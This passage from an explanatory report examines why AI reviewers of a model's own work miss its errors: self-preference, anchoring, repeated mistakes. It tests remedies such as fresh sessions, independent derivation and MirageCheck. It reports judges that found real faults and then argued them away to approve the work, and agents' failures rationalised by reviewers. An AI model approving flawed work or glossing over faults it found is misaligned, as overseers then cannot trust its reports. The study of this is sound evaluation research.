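| Second review in the author's session | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

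The fresh session did significantly better than the second review in the author's session (p = 0.004). Its lead over the subagent narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), and its lead over a single review in the author's session could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The experiment therefore supports using a new session for a second look, but it doesn't establish that a fresh session is better than a single review in the author's session.

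The first version of the paper did make the broader claim. It tested only the first of the three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2% and beat all three alternatives, but it stated that the ranking held in every run. The fresh session scored 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two runs and came first in neither. When Song rechecked the records, he also found that 92% of the fault descriptions in one run of the single same-session review appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. He dropped that run because he could not confirm that the descriptions were real model output. It had been the weakest run for that condition, and all three comparisons would still be significant if it were included.

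The reviews also differed in language. The artifacts were in Korean, and reviewers in the author's session wrote in Korean, while the fresh sessions and subagents wrote in English. The model may reason better in English, but the scoring program matched keywords against a Korean answer key, so it may have given the English reviews too little credit. In Song's sequel, *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), an improved matching program raised the fresh session's F1 from 28.6% to 37.6% with no change in the quality of the reviews.

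Two things probably explain why Song's gap is so much smaller than the one Khullar and colleagues found. Song asked for a list of faults, which leaves a reviewer less room to be generous than a score does. The errors were also planted, so the reviewer in the author's session was not defending mistakes the author had made in good faith, and Khullar and colleagues found the bias weakest on work the reviewer had not really produced.

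### Accepting a correction is different from finding an error

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no sign that models defend their own drafts against valid corrections. They used instructions that a program can check, such as writing everything in capitals or including a given word. When a model's draft broke an instruction, they generated a small edit that the program confirmed as a fix. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a different model made the same decision in a new conversation. Neither was told that a program had verified the edit.

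Over 85 drafts, authors rejected 15.3% of the valid fixes and fresh models rejected 20.4%. The gap of −5.1 points suggests that authors were slightly more willing to accept corrections, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −12.9 to +2.7, so there may be no difference. In 38 of 39 rejections by authors, the author claimed that the edit was inadequate or broke something else, such as a limerick's rhyme scheme.

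A serious weakness of the comparison is that the fresh judge always came from a different model family. The author models' rejection rates stayed between 13.7% and 17.5% in all four families, while the fresh judges' rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%. The gap for any one family therefore mostly reflects how strict its comparison model was. Guey and Bougault also chose cheaper models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, because stronger ones broke too few instructions. They estimated that the smallest effect they could have detected was about 13 points.

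Even so, the result is compatible with self-attribution bias. Someone else had already found the fault and written the repair, so the author only had to agree. A reviewer has to notice the fault unprompted, and authorship seems to interfere with that step. Similarly, *Self-Correction Bench* found that inserting a word that signals a correction after a model's own error reduced its blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no further training. The models could fix the error once prompted to look for it.

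### What to hand over and what to withhold

A fresh reviewer sees only what somebody passes to it, so the choice of material matters as much as the new session.

A reviewer needs to know the task to catch errors that depend on what the user wanted. In the shop example, a reviewer that sees only the code can't know that $72 is the wrong price. It needs the discount rule, preferably in the words of the person who set it, because the author's summary would pass on any misreading. Song's results seem to favor withholding the original request, since the subagent that saw it did worse than the fresh session that didn't. In Song's later comparison of reviewers from other developers, withholding the request raised F1 by 2.2 and 3.0 points for the two weaker models and lowered it by 0.2 for the strongest, though he did not test these differences for significance. But many of the planted errors were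 wrong whatever the user had asked for, such as a function for counting business days that included Saturdays and a presentation script that credited OpenAI with a protocol Anthropic had created.

A reviewer that gets a finished report without the data can check only whether the report is internally consistent. Song had fresh sessions review his own paper. One found 15 errors, including mismatches between the abstract and the results, and a later one found that seven of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. Yet the published first version still contained the false statement about the ranking and figures attributed to another paper that doesn't contain them. A reviewer could have caught the false statement by looking at the run-by-run scores, and the misattributed figures by opening the cited paper.

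Fresh sessions with access to the underlying records have done better. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes how two separate Claude Fable 5 sessions audited the work of a lead analyst from the same model family. The lead had read part of the records and declared the control condition clean. The first audit scanned all of them and found that the control had the same drift the study was looking for elsewhere, so the researchers had to repair their detector before the main experiment began. The second audit recomputed every headline number with its own program and found that the original program missed some cases. Because the lead and its auditors may share a tendency to overlook certain violations, the researchers also had a model from another family check two of the main analyses.

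The parts of the conversation to withhold from the reviewer are the author's reasoning and its claims of success. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding tool Claude Code, recommends showing the reviewer the changed lines of code and the criteria, but not the reasoning behind the change. *CoWriter* (2026) applies the same rule to writing. Its reviewer reads the current document and the stated goal and can look up source material, but can't see the chat history. *Best practices* also advises asking for evidence that the tests passed, such as the command the author ran and its output, instead of a statement that they did. It is harder to decide whether the reviewer should see the author's work log, because the log mixes such evidence with the author's arguments.

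A session that doesn't see the earlier conversation can also check a wider range of features. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a GPT-6.1 Sol session that spent 8.2 hours reproducing an existing program and then continued for another hour. In that hour it made 55 comparisons with the original program, 52 of them about syntax highlighting for different languages, although only one of the 173 failing tests involved highlighting. Two new sessions that started from the same code compared 37 and 22 features, against six for the old session, and began to pass more tests within half an hour. This was one session on one task. On two other tasks, the continued session kept improving, and a new session's early lead was only about half a point.

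*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) isolates the effect of the conversation history more carefully, though for revising text rather than reviewing it. The researchers took cases in which a model's revisions had begun to repeat themselves and let it continue from the same draft and feedback, with or without its earlier conversation. Most attempts failed either way, but removing the conversation raised the share of successful revisions from 10.8% to 21.7% for a Llama model and from 3.3% to 8.3% for a GLM model.

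A fresh reviewer can still be too generous, so its instructions may need adjusting. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic reported on building applications with one agent that wrote the code and another that judged it. In early runs, the judge found real problems, then argued that they were unimportant and approved the work. Its grading became reasonable only after the engineer spent several rounds comparing its logs with their own judgment and rewriting its instructions. The engineer still found it much easier to make a separate judge skeptical than to make the author critical of its own work. Instructions can also make a reviewer too critical. Anthropic warns in its guide that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even if the work is sound, and suggests asking only for those that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

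### Whether to say who wrote the work

Studies of authorship labels appear to disagree. Khullar and colleagues found that stating who wrote a piece of code had little effect, while Chae and colleagues found that labels alone changed scores. The studies differ in what the models judged and in how small an effect the designs could detect.

| Study | Work judged | Effect of labeling the work as the judge's own |
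|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues | Insecure code changes | Usually under 0.5 points on a ten-point scale |
| Guey and Bougault, early pilot | Verified fixes to drafts | 44.3% of fixes accepted, against 43.5% |
| Chae and colleagues | Sets of story ingredients | +0.43 points on a seven-point scale |
| Chae and colleagues | Research proposals | +0.20 points overall on a ten-point scale |

Part of the disagreement comes from the rating scales. A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range. The half point that Khullar and colleagues treat as small is 5% of their scale, and the shift for research proposals is only about 2%. Chae and colleagues could detect shifts this small because they collected 4,800 ratings of matched items and used a statistical model to remove differences between judges.

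The kind of work probably matters as well, because a label can influence a score more easily when the judgment depends on taste, such as how original a set of story ingredients is, than when the judge can point to a definite fault, such as an insecure line of code. This explanation is plausible but untested, since Chae and colleagues did not test any task with a verifiable answer, and the pilot that did used only 35 fixes to 11 drafts.

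Labels can also lower scores. Six of Chae and colleagues' ten judges rated a selection higher when it was called their own, and lower when it was called another model's, than when it had no label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for their "own" selections, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the "other" model's. For the research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the score for feasibility. A team that tells the reviewer a rival model wrote the work, to make it stricter, may therefore get a lower score that is no more accurate. Leaving out names, including those in file headers and notes attached to code changes, avoids the problem and has no drawback.

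### Rewriting the work to hide its author

Even after the labels are removed, the wording can still identify the author. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested how much of the wording has to change to prevent this. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts and gave reasons for their answers. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's, and the researchers looked at the cases where its own was wrong and the other was right.

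They had a separate model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. This made the judges less likely to recognize their answers and more likely to choose the right one. Kimi K2's accuracy, for example, rose from 28.8% to 32.2%, and Mistral Small's from 26.8% to 33.5%. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and altered answers, and the change had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer. But both models still chose their own wrong answer about two times in three. When the researchers included the cases where the judge's own answer was right, overall accuracy rose for six of the nine models but fell for some strong judges, including DeepSeek-V3, which dropped 2.8 points.

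Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer to remove the remaining difference in style. They expected the bias to shrink further, but it grew. The judge could still tell the answers apart by their content, and it favored the one it agreed with. Hiding authorship can't remove this bias, because the judge would have to question its own assessment of which answer is correct.

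Restyling code worked better in a small test. An outside model rewrote solutions by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B in a different programming style, and the researchers discarded the 2% that no longer gave the same output. When Llama 3.3 judged its own wrong solutions against correct ones by GPT-3.5 Turbo, restyling raised its rate of correct choices from 22.7% to 54.6%. In comparisons with several other models' solutions, one or both Llama judges did not improve.

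A team that may use only one model would have to rewrite the work with that model, and the result would probably still be in its style. The team would also have to check that the rewrite kept the meaning, which for code means running the code before and after. If such a check exists, running it on the original code will often be a better use of effort than disguising the author.

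## Working out the answer before reading the author's

In independent derivation, the reviewer works out its own answer from the task alone before reading the author's. If the two agree, that is some evidence that the author was right, and if they differ, the reviewer knows what to check. Without this step, a reviewer reads the author's answer before judging it, even in a fresh context with the author's name and reasoning removed.

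### The procedure

One model can do all of this, preferably in two sessions. In the first, it derives an answer from the task without seeing the artifact. In the second, it is given the task again and compares that answer with the artifact.

1. Restate the task. The reviewer lists what the original request requires.
2. Derive an answer. If the task has one right answer, the reviewer works it out. If many answers would do, as with a report or the design of a program, the reviewer lists properties that any good answer must have.
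3. Record the result. The derivation session saves its answer to a file that the comparison session can read but not change, and then ends.
4. Open the artifact and compare it with the saved answer item by item.
5. Settle each disagreement. The reviewer looks for a check on which the two answers predict different results, carries it out and goes by the outcome.

In the shop example, the derivation session reads the discount rule and works out that a member with a $10 voucher pays $70 for a $100 order. The comparison session runs the author's code on the same order and gets $72. Running the code on an order without a voucher can't show which reading of the rule is right, because both then give $80. The voucher reduces the discount only in the author's code, and the rule forbids that, so the code is wrong.

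A list of properties would have caught the same error. One property might be that a voucher lowers the final price by exactly its face value, but the author's code lowers it by only $8. Programmers who write tests before the code work in much the same way.

Saving the answer to a file stops the reviewer from changing it after seeing the author's, and shows anyone who later checks the review which answer came first. A single session can do the whole procedure if it writes out its answer before opening the artifact, but it could still reinterpret that answer afterward. Without the last step, the procedure only compares two answers from the same model.

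### Anchoring

Working out the answer first is meant to prevent anchoring, in which seeing an answer pulls the reviewer's judgment toward it. Unlike self-preference, anchoring does not depend on who wrote the answer.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), one of the first systematic studies of models as judges, reports that the answers a model is judging can mislead it. GPT-4 misjudged answers to an elementary mathematics problem that it solved correctly when asked separately. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 had the same weakness.

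*Verification Mirage* shows how readily a small model can accept a proposed answer. The test used 255 questions about medical images, each with two different answers, one of which Phi-4 had already accepted. When given the other answer instead, Phi-4 accepted that too in 187 cases (73%). Among the 68 questions where the two answers were a plain yes and a plain no, it accepted both 63 times.

Larger models also agree too readily. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, had models review about 1,300 recordings of AI agents using websites and desktop programs. GPT-4.1 Mini recognized only 40% of the failed attempts as failures, GPT-4.1 64% and GPT-5 78%. When the agent had made a mistake, the reviewer often wrote reasoning that justified it. Majority voting over several verdicts hardly helped, because wrong verdicts on failed attempts were about as common as right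 ones.

### Earlier versions of the method

Zheng and colleagues tried two remedies in a small test of ten mathematics questions. GPT-4 compared two models' answers to each question in both orders, making 20 judgments in total. It called a wrong answer right in 14 of them with the ordinary instructions, in 6 when it reasoned step by step, and in 3 when it had a reference solution to compare with, a method known as reference-guided judging.

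*SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023) applies the idea to each step of a mathematical solution. The model identifies what the step is meant to achieve and which earlier facts it relies on. In a separate call, it redoes the step from those facts without seeing the original. In a last call, it decides whether the new result supports the original, contradicts it or has no direct bearing on it.

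In SelfCheck's worked example, the task is to find the area enclosed by the complex numbers z for which the real part of 1/z is 1/6. The solution correctly reaches the equation 6x = x² + y², but then turns it into a circle with center (1.5, 0) and radius 1.5. The regenerated step gives a circle with center (3, 0) and radius 3, so the method marks the original step as probably wrong. SelfCheck stops at the contradiction, but testing a point on each circle can show which is right. The original circle passes through z = 3, where 1/z is 1/3. The regenerated circle passes through z = 6, where 1/z is 1/6, as the problem requires.

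On 100 multiple-choice mathematics questions, GPT-3.5's balanced accuracy was 55.0% when it judged a whole solution at once and 66.7% with SelfCheck, which has the model regenerate each step. Most of the gain came from splitting the check into smaller tasks. The model reached 63.1% when it looked for errors in each step directly, with the relevant facts already picked out, so regenerating the step added only 3.6 points.

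Miao and colleagues also used the checks to choose between two solutions to the same problem. On primary-school problems, GPT-4's checks of its own solutions did not raise accuracy (−0.2 points), while checks by the weaker GPT-3.5 raised it by 1.0 point. On competition problems, GPT-4's checks of its own solutions raised accuracy by 3.4 points and GPT-3.5's checks raised it by 1.0. The researchers suggest that a different model makes fewer of the same mistakes, which helps more when the problems are easy enough for the weaker model.

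*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to factual claims. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to test its claims, answers those questions and revises the draft. In one example, ChatGPT's list of politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton. Asked separately where she was born, the model correctly answered Chicago. Only about 17% of the names in Llama 65B's lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly.

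The researchers varied whether the model could see the draft while it answered the questions. On short biographies, the draft scored 55.9 for factual accuracy. The score rose to 60.8 when the questions and answers shared a context with the draft, and to 63.7 in the "factored" version, where the model answered each question in a separate context without the draft. It rose to 71.4 when the model also explicitly compared each answer with the draft. The explicit comparison contributed more than hiding the draft did, which is a reason not to skip it.

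Open questions gave somewhat more precise lists than yes/no questions (22% of the names were right, against 19%), and the researchers noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim stated in a yes/no question whether or not it was true. A reviewer should therefore ask "What does the member pay?" rather than "Does the member pay $72?"

Andrade and colleagues adapted the method to work that has no single right answer. In their self-grounded verification, the model first sees only the task and the opening screen, and describes what doing the task well would involve. It then judges the recording of the agent's work against that description. If the task is to buy the cheapest phone case of a certain kind, the description would include sorting or comparing prices, so the model is less likely to approve an agent that bought the first search result.

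This raised the share of failures that GPT-5 recognized from 78% to 87% and barely changed the share of successes it accepted (86% to 85%). For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had also driven the agent in the larger of the two sets of tasks, recognition of failures rose from 55% to 76%, but acceptance of successes fell from 94% to 88%. On the web tasks, the model's own descriptions worked better than the benchmark's human-written criteria. Some agreement bias remained in nearly every model. Andrade and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors to misread screenshots, which no description written in advance can prevent.

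### Evidence for looking at an answer first

Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, found that seeing an answer first can help a model, even if the answer is arbitrary. They gave models a problem with a guess, which was always "1" for mathematics problems and a random option for multiple-choice questions, and asked them to check the guess before solving the problem. Across eight models of different sizes, this gave higher accuracy than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and the answers were 20–50% longer. With this prompt, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 94.9% on a difficult set of science questions, making about 30% fewer errors than before.

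Their explanation is that checking an answer makes the model write out conditions it might otherwise overlook. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents. A model that has to check whether the ball costs $1 works out that the bat would cost $2 and the total would be $3, so it writes down both conditions before it starts to solve the problem.

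These results are weaker evidence against independent derivation than they seem. The models were asked to solve problems rather than to accept or reject a guess, and a guess of "1" is easy to reject. A reviewer sees a plausible answer, often one it would have given itself. Wu and Yao also found that models, especially smaller ones, got a substantial number of problems wrong with the guess that they had solved correctly without it.

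When no simple guess was available, as in programming, the model checked its own previous answer without seeing the reasoning behind it. Llama 3.1 8B solved 90.2% of one set of programming problems this way, compared with 85.9% when it also saw its earlier reasoning and 81.1% with a single attempt. This supports withholding the author's reasoning. It also suggests adding a step to the procedure, in which the reviewer records its own answer, then substitutes the author's answer into the conditions of the task and checks whether they hold.

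### Starting from the task or from the author's claims

The experiments above mostly concern short questions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied longer programming work in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*. A harness is the software that lets a model read files, edit them and run commands. Seven models did tasks from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench (tasks on a command line) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). When a model had finished, a critic in a fresh context inspected the result, ran its own checks and returned its findings for one round of corrections.

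The researchers varied how the critic reviewed the work and what it saw. A task-first critic began by listing the task's requirements and the places where a solution that looked right could still be wrong. A claim-guided critic also did this, and went through the author's changes and statements, trying to disprove each claim. Critics of both kinds saw either the changes alone or the changes with the full work log. The table gives the average gain over no review in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points.

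| Critic's approach | Critic's material | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-first | Changes only | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Claim-guided | Changes only | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Task-first | Changes and work log | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| Claim-guided | Changes and work log | +8.4 | +6.1 |

Task-first review did better in three of the four comparisons, by 1.0 to 1.5 points, and worse in the fourth, by 2.2 points. These differences are small for an experiment with a few dozen tasks per benchmark. One of them also depends on the starting point, because the claim-guided critic that saw only the changes had a higher baseline on Terminal-Bench and finished with a slightly higher share of solved tasks than its task-first counterpart (62.7% against 62.0%).

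The work log helped on Terminal-Bench but not consistently on SWE-bench Verified, and it made the critic 29–43% more expensive. In a third test, people compared visual and interactive products, such as games, without knowing which version had been reviewed. They preferred the reviewed versions by a wider margin when the critic had seen only the changes. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic the task and the changes by default.

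The evidence is much clearer that some form of separate review helps. All four designs improved the average on both benchmarks, at no more than 1.25 times the original cost. Asking the author to reread its changes before finishing added only 0.7 and 0.5 points. In one task, the author had to write a search pattern that finds dates on lines that also contain an internet address. It tested the pattern and declared the task complete. The critic then tried a line with the date before the address, and the pattern missed it.

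For same-model review, the study has two limitations:

- The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which was never the author. Two of the seven authors were also Qwen models. They gained more than the average from all four designs on Terminal-Bench and less than the average on SWE-bench Verified, so the results show no consistent effect of being related. The gains may partly come from having a second model, and a critic identical to the author could do worse.
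- Even the task-first critic had the author's changes in its context when it wrote its list of requirements. The experiment therefore compares instructions about where to start, and does not test a derivation made before the reviewer has seen the work.

One of the researchers' instructions is useful for repeated reviews by any model. When a critic reviewed corrected work, it received its previous list of requirements but first had to derive the requirements again from the task. It then had to start by checking any that were missing from the old list. This keeps the critic from anchoring on its earlier review.

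### When the reviewer derives the same wrong answer

Independent derivation does little against shared errors. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) objects that a model using Chain-of-Verification without outside data may confirm its own errors, particularly in specialized fields such as engineering. *Verification Mirage* measured how often this happens.

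In one study, six small open models answered questions from five collections of medical images, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh context. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and collection, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and 48.5% of all verdicts were wrong. In 27 of the 30, the model was more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

The models also made 122,364 judgments of one another's wrong answers without knowing who had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each reviewer was and how convincing each author's errors were, the researchers found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer (the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection) were still 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the reviewer had produced that answer itself. A reviewer that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% of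 its own at the low end of that range and about 90% at the high end.

General favoritism explains only part of this. The models were also more likely to accept their own right answers than other models' right answers, but in a balanced sample the advantage for their own answers was 7.1 percentage points larger when the answers were wrong (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). Shared blind spots could explain the difference, though the researchers did not establish the cause.

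They then tested whether anchoring was the cause by having each model answer the question again without seeing its first answer. When the first answer was wrong, the second was the same or compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. In a follow-up analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new attempts were right. Anchoring was therefore not the main problem for these models, which mostly misread the image the same way both times.

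A reviewer that answers the question again and accepts whatever agrees with its second attempt will treat a repeated error as confirmation. In the comparison of review methods, this approach accepted 89.6% of wrong answers, while an ordinary review accepted 72.9%.

The second attempt did help when the researchers used it only to recheck answers that an ordinary review had accepted. In this test, on one of the five collections, the model answered again and withdrew the acceptance if the two answers disagreed. This lowered the false acceptance rate from 72.5% to 64.9% and raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 58.2%. A team should therefore use an independent derivation to find reasons for doubt, and not let agreement overrule a reviewer that has already found a fault.

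### MirageCheck

The researchers' own method, MirageCheck, uses a second answer to decide what to look for in the image. It rechecks only the answers that an ordinary review has accepted. The same model carries out every stage, in new contexts that contain only what the stage requires:

- Contrast: The model answers the question again without seeing the author's answer. It then receives both answers, without the image, and writes a neutral question that would tell them apart. If one answer implies a single nodule on a scan and the other implies two, the question might be how many nodules are visible.
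- Measure: The model sees the image and the neutral question, but neither of the answers. It records what it observes, and this record can't change afterward.
- Bind: The model sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which one is the author's. It picks the answer that the observation supports. The acceptance stands only if that is the author's answer.

This step settles the answer, and each stage includes precautions against anchoring. The precaution in the Measure stage seems to matter most. When the researchers let the model see both answers while it examined the image, the false acceptance rate rose by about 3 points on a sample of cases.

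The table shows the averages over all six models and five collections. The rates of rejected right answers follow from the other two columns.

| Review method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 72.91% | 16% | 55.52% |
| Answering again without seeing the answer | 89.60% | 5% | 52.58% |
| Self-grounded verification | 58.89% | 26% | 57.78% |
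| MirageCheck | 39.51% | 38% | 61.24% |

MirageCheck cut false acceptance by 19 points compared with self-grounded verification, the next best method, though a breakdown by model in the same study implies a fall of 14.6 points. Balanced accuracy rose by only about 3.5 points, to 61.24%, because MirageCheck also rejected many more right answers. That is still not far above chance. On the hardest collection, MirageCheck's balanced accuracy was slightly below that of an ordinary review.

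The method also needs about nine calls to the model per answer, but the extra calls alone don't explain the improvement. On two collections, a majority vote of nine ordinary reviews accepted 76% of wrong answers, while MirageCheck accepted 56%.

Another experiment supports the idea that a check has to address the exact point in dispute. Five models judged statements about whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. They were right 48% of the time without help, 44% when given a true but irrelevant measurement, such as the region's height when the question was about left and right, and 57% when given the relevant measurement.

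These were small models working on images, and a model that misreads an image will often misread it again on a second look. Text and code allow checks that don't depend on the model's perception, such as running a program, and stronger models may repeat their errors less often. The rates probably don't apply to current frontier models, but the reasons for separating the stages should.

### Feedback loops that lock in errors

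Many systems send the reviewer's verdict back to the author, which then tries again. A wrong acceptance does more damage in these systems because it leads the author to keep the error.

*Verification Mirage* ran a loop of review and revision for five rounds. In each round, a reviewer in a fresh context judged the current answer, and the author received the verdict and explanation before answering again. Depending on the collection, 66.9% to 96.0% of the answers that were wrong at the start were still wrong at the end, with the reviewer's approval. Only 1.5% to 5.9% were corrected. The loop also made some right answers wrong, and average accuracy fell from 41.20% before the first round to 38.58% after the last.

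With MirageCheck as the reviewer, accuracy ended at 41.27%, so the loop no longer harmed the answers but didn't improve them either. The share of initially wrong answers that were wrongly accepted at least once during the five rounds fell from 87.67% to 42.72%, though for one model, MedGemma, it rose on three of the five collections.

Repeated attempts can work if the reviewer detects enough of the failures. Andrade and colleagues let an agent try web tasks up to three times with feedback. With an ordinary reviewer, the share of completed tasks soon stopped rising. It rose by up to 10.4 percentage points with self-grounded verification, and by up to 21 with a benchmark script that checked for the correct outcome. Self-grounded verification therefore achieved only about half of the possible gain.

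A team that runs a loop can limit the damage by sending back the failed check and its output, and by deriving the expected answer again from the task in each round. It should also not treat the number of approvals as a measure of confidence, because in these experiments a wrong answer that had been through five rounds had usually been approved at least once.

### Rejecting good work

Independent derivation also creates the opposite risk: a reviewer may get the answer wrong, hold on to it and reject correct work. If the derivation session misreads the shop's rule and arrives at $72, the comparison session will object to correct code that charges $70. Mahbub and Feng found that judges favor the answer they agree with. That applies here too, except that the judge now starts with a written answer of its own.

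Each of the methods above loses some right answers. The best version of Chain-of-Verification cut the average number of wrong names in Llama 65B's lists from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the average number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38. In the medical tests, an ordinary review rejected 16% of right answers, while MirageCheck rejected 38%.

A false-alarm rate this high may be acceptable when the author is often wrong, but not when it is usually right. Suppose an author gets 95 of 100 artifacts right, and the reviewer has MirageCheck's average rates. The reviewer would catch 3 of the 5 wrong artifacts and reject 36 of the 95 right ones, so someone who looked into the rejections would find 12 false alarms for every real error.

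The harm a false alarm does depends on what a rejection leads to. If a rejection discards the work, every false alarm throws away good work. If it only asks the author to look again, most false alarms do little harm. When Andrade and colleagues used self-grounded verification to supervise an agent during its work, the reviewer raised mistaken objections in 7.4% of the tasks, but these turned success into failure in only 0.8% of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues let the author respond to the critic's findings, and the share of tasks solved fell in 5 of the 56 combinations of author, review design and benchmark, by at most 3.4 percentage points.

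A reviewer and an author can disagree without either being wrong, because an equation can have several correct simplifications and a request can have several reasonable interpretations. SelfCheck allows for this with a third verdict, "not directly related", which lowers confidence in a solution much less than a contradiction does. Zhang and colleagues instead told their critics to treat work as unfinished if a requirement was ambiguous and the author might have misread it. That is reasonable if someone can clarify the request, but otherwise it makes false alarms more likely.

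The reviewer should therefore reject an artifact only when it can name a check that the artifact fails, and should report any other disagreement as unresolved. It should also run the check on its own answer, which may be the one that fails. A dispute about what the task means has to go to whoever set it.

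## How independent a second attempt by the same model is

If a reviewer works out an answer for itself and gets the same one as the author, the answer is more likely to be right. How much more likely depends on the repeat rate, the probability that a second attempt reproduces the author's mistake.

### What agreement is worth

The calculation needs three probabilities:

- p is the chance that the author is wrong.
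- r, the repeat rate, is the chance that the reviewer gives the same wrong answer when the author is wrong.
- q is the chance that the reviewer gives the right answer when the author does.

The two runs agree on a right answer with probability (1 − p) × q, and on a wrong one with probability p × r. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that an agreed answer is right:

odds of being right = (1 − p)/p × q/r

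Before the review the odds were (1 − p)/p, so agreement multiplies them by q/r. The error rate among agreed answers is:

p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose an author gives 100 answers and gets 20 wrong (p = 0.20), and the reviewer reproduces 80% of the right answers (q = 0.80). The reviewer then agrees with 64 right answers. The number of wrong answers it agrees with depends on r.

| Repeat rate r | Wrong answers agreed with, out of 20 | Factor q/r | Error rate among agreed answers | Error rate among disputed answers |
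|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 16 | 1.5% | 54% |
| 0.60 | 12 | 1.33 | 15.8% | 33% |
| 0.79 | 15.8 | 1.01 | 19.8% | 21% |

The bottom row uses the rate that *Verification Mirage* found for small models reading medical images. Since 20% of the answers were wrong before review, agreement there is hardly better than no review. If r rose above q, agreement would be a sign of error.

Making the reviewer more independent lowers the error rate among agreed answers more than making it more capable. With r at 0.60, a reviewer that reproduced every right answer would lower that rate only from 15.8% to 13.0%. Halving r to 0.30 while keeping q at 0.80 would lower it to 8.6%.

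The repeat rate is an average over different kinds of mistake. In the shop example, a slip such as typing 2% for 20% would rarely happen twice, but a model that misunderstands the voucher rule may misunderstand it every time. Suppose half of the author's errors are misreadings that always recur and half are slips that recur 10% of the time. The repeat rate is then 55%. If the reviewer derives the answer twice and accepts only when both results match the author's, 50.5% of the errors still get through. Further derivations add little because the first already catches 90% of the slips and none of them can catch the misreadings.

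### How often a model repeats a wrong answer

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured something close to the repeat rate. He ran two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, eight times on each of 1,171 problems, both with and without a written chain of reasoning before the answer. For each problem that a model got wrong at least twice, he calculated the chance that two of its wrong answers were the same. If n attempts were wrong and n_a of them gave the wrong answer a, that chance is the sum over all wrong answers of:

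n_a × (n_a − 1) / (n × (n − 1))

If five attempts are wrong and give 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20, the chance that two of them picked at random give the same answer is 3 × 2 / (5 × 4), or 0.3.

On mathematics problems with open-ended answers, two wrong attempts by the same model gave the same answer at average rates of 0.10 to 0.59, depending on the model, the problem set and whether reasoning was on. On multiple-choice questions the average rates were 0.59 to 0.77, whereas wrong choices picked at random would match a third of the time with four options and a ninth of the time with ten.

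Reasoning made wrong answers match more often in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. On one set of mathematics problems, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. The increase also appeared in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to problems the model got wrong in both modes. This suggests it did not arise only because the models got a smaller, different set of problems wrong when they reasoned. Reasoning still helped overall, cutting the share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts were right from 36.9% to 13.6%.

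These figures are higher than the repeat rate, r, because they cover only cases where both attempts were wrong. Multiplying them by the chance that the second attempt is wrong when the first is gives r. If that chance is 70% and wrong answers match half the time, r is 0.35, and the error rate among agreed answers in the example above is 9.9%.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors a model repeats every time it answers a question stay as frequent, or become more frequent, as models grow. Giving more weight to the model's more confident answers doesn't help much either. Althoubi tried seven ways of doing this on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests.

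Qwen3 is well behind the best current models, so a team should measure its own repeat rate. The 120 wrong artifacts from the test for a small team would give a rough estimate. The reviewer derives each answer from the task alone, and the team counts how often the reviewer repeats the author's error. If that happens 48 times, r is 0.40 (95% confidence interval about 0.31 to 0.49). With p = 0.20 and q = 0.80, 11.1% of agreed answers would be wrong, with a range of about 9% to 13% over that interval.

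### N-version programming

Software engineers faced the same question decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. The system runs every version on the same input and uses the output that most of them give. If the versions fail independently, the chance that most of them fail at once is tiny.

Supporters also proposed an easy way of testing, in which engineers would run two versions on many inputs and treat the output as correct wherever the two agreed. A reviewer makes the same inference when its answer matches the author's.

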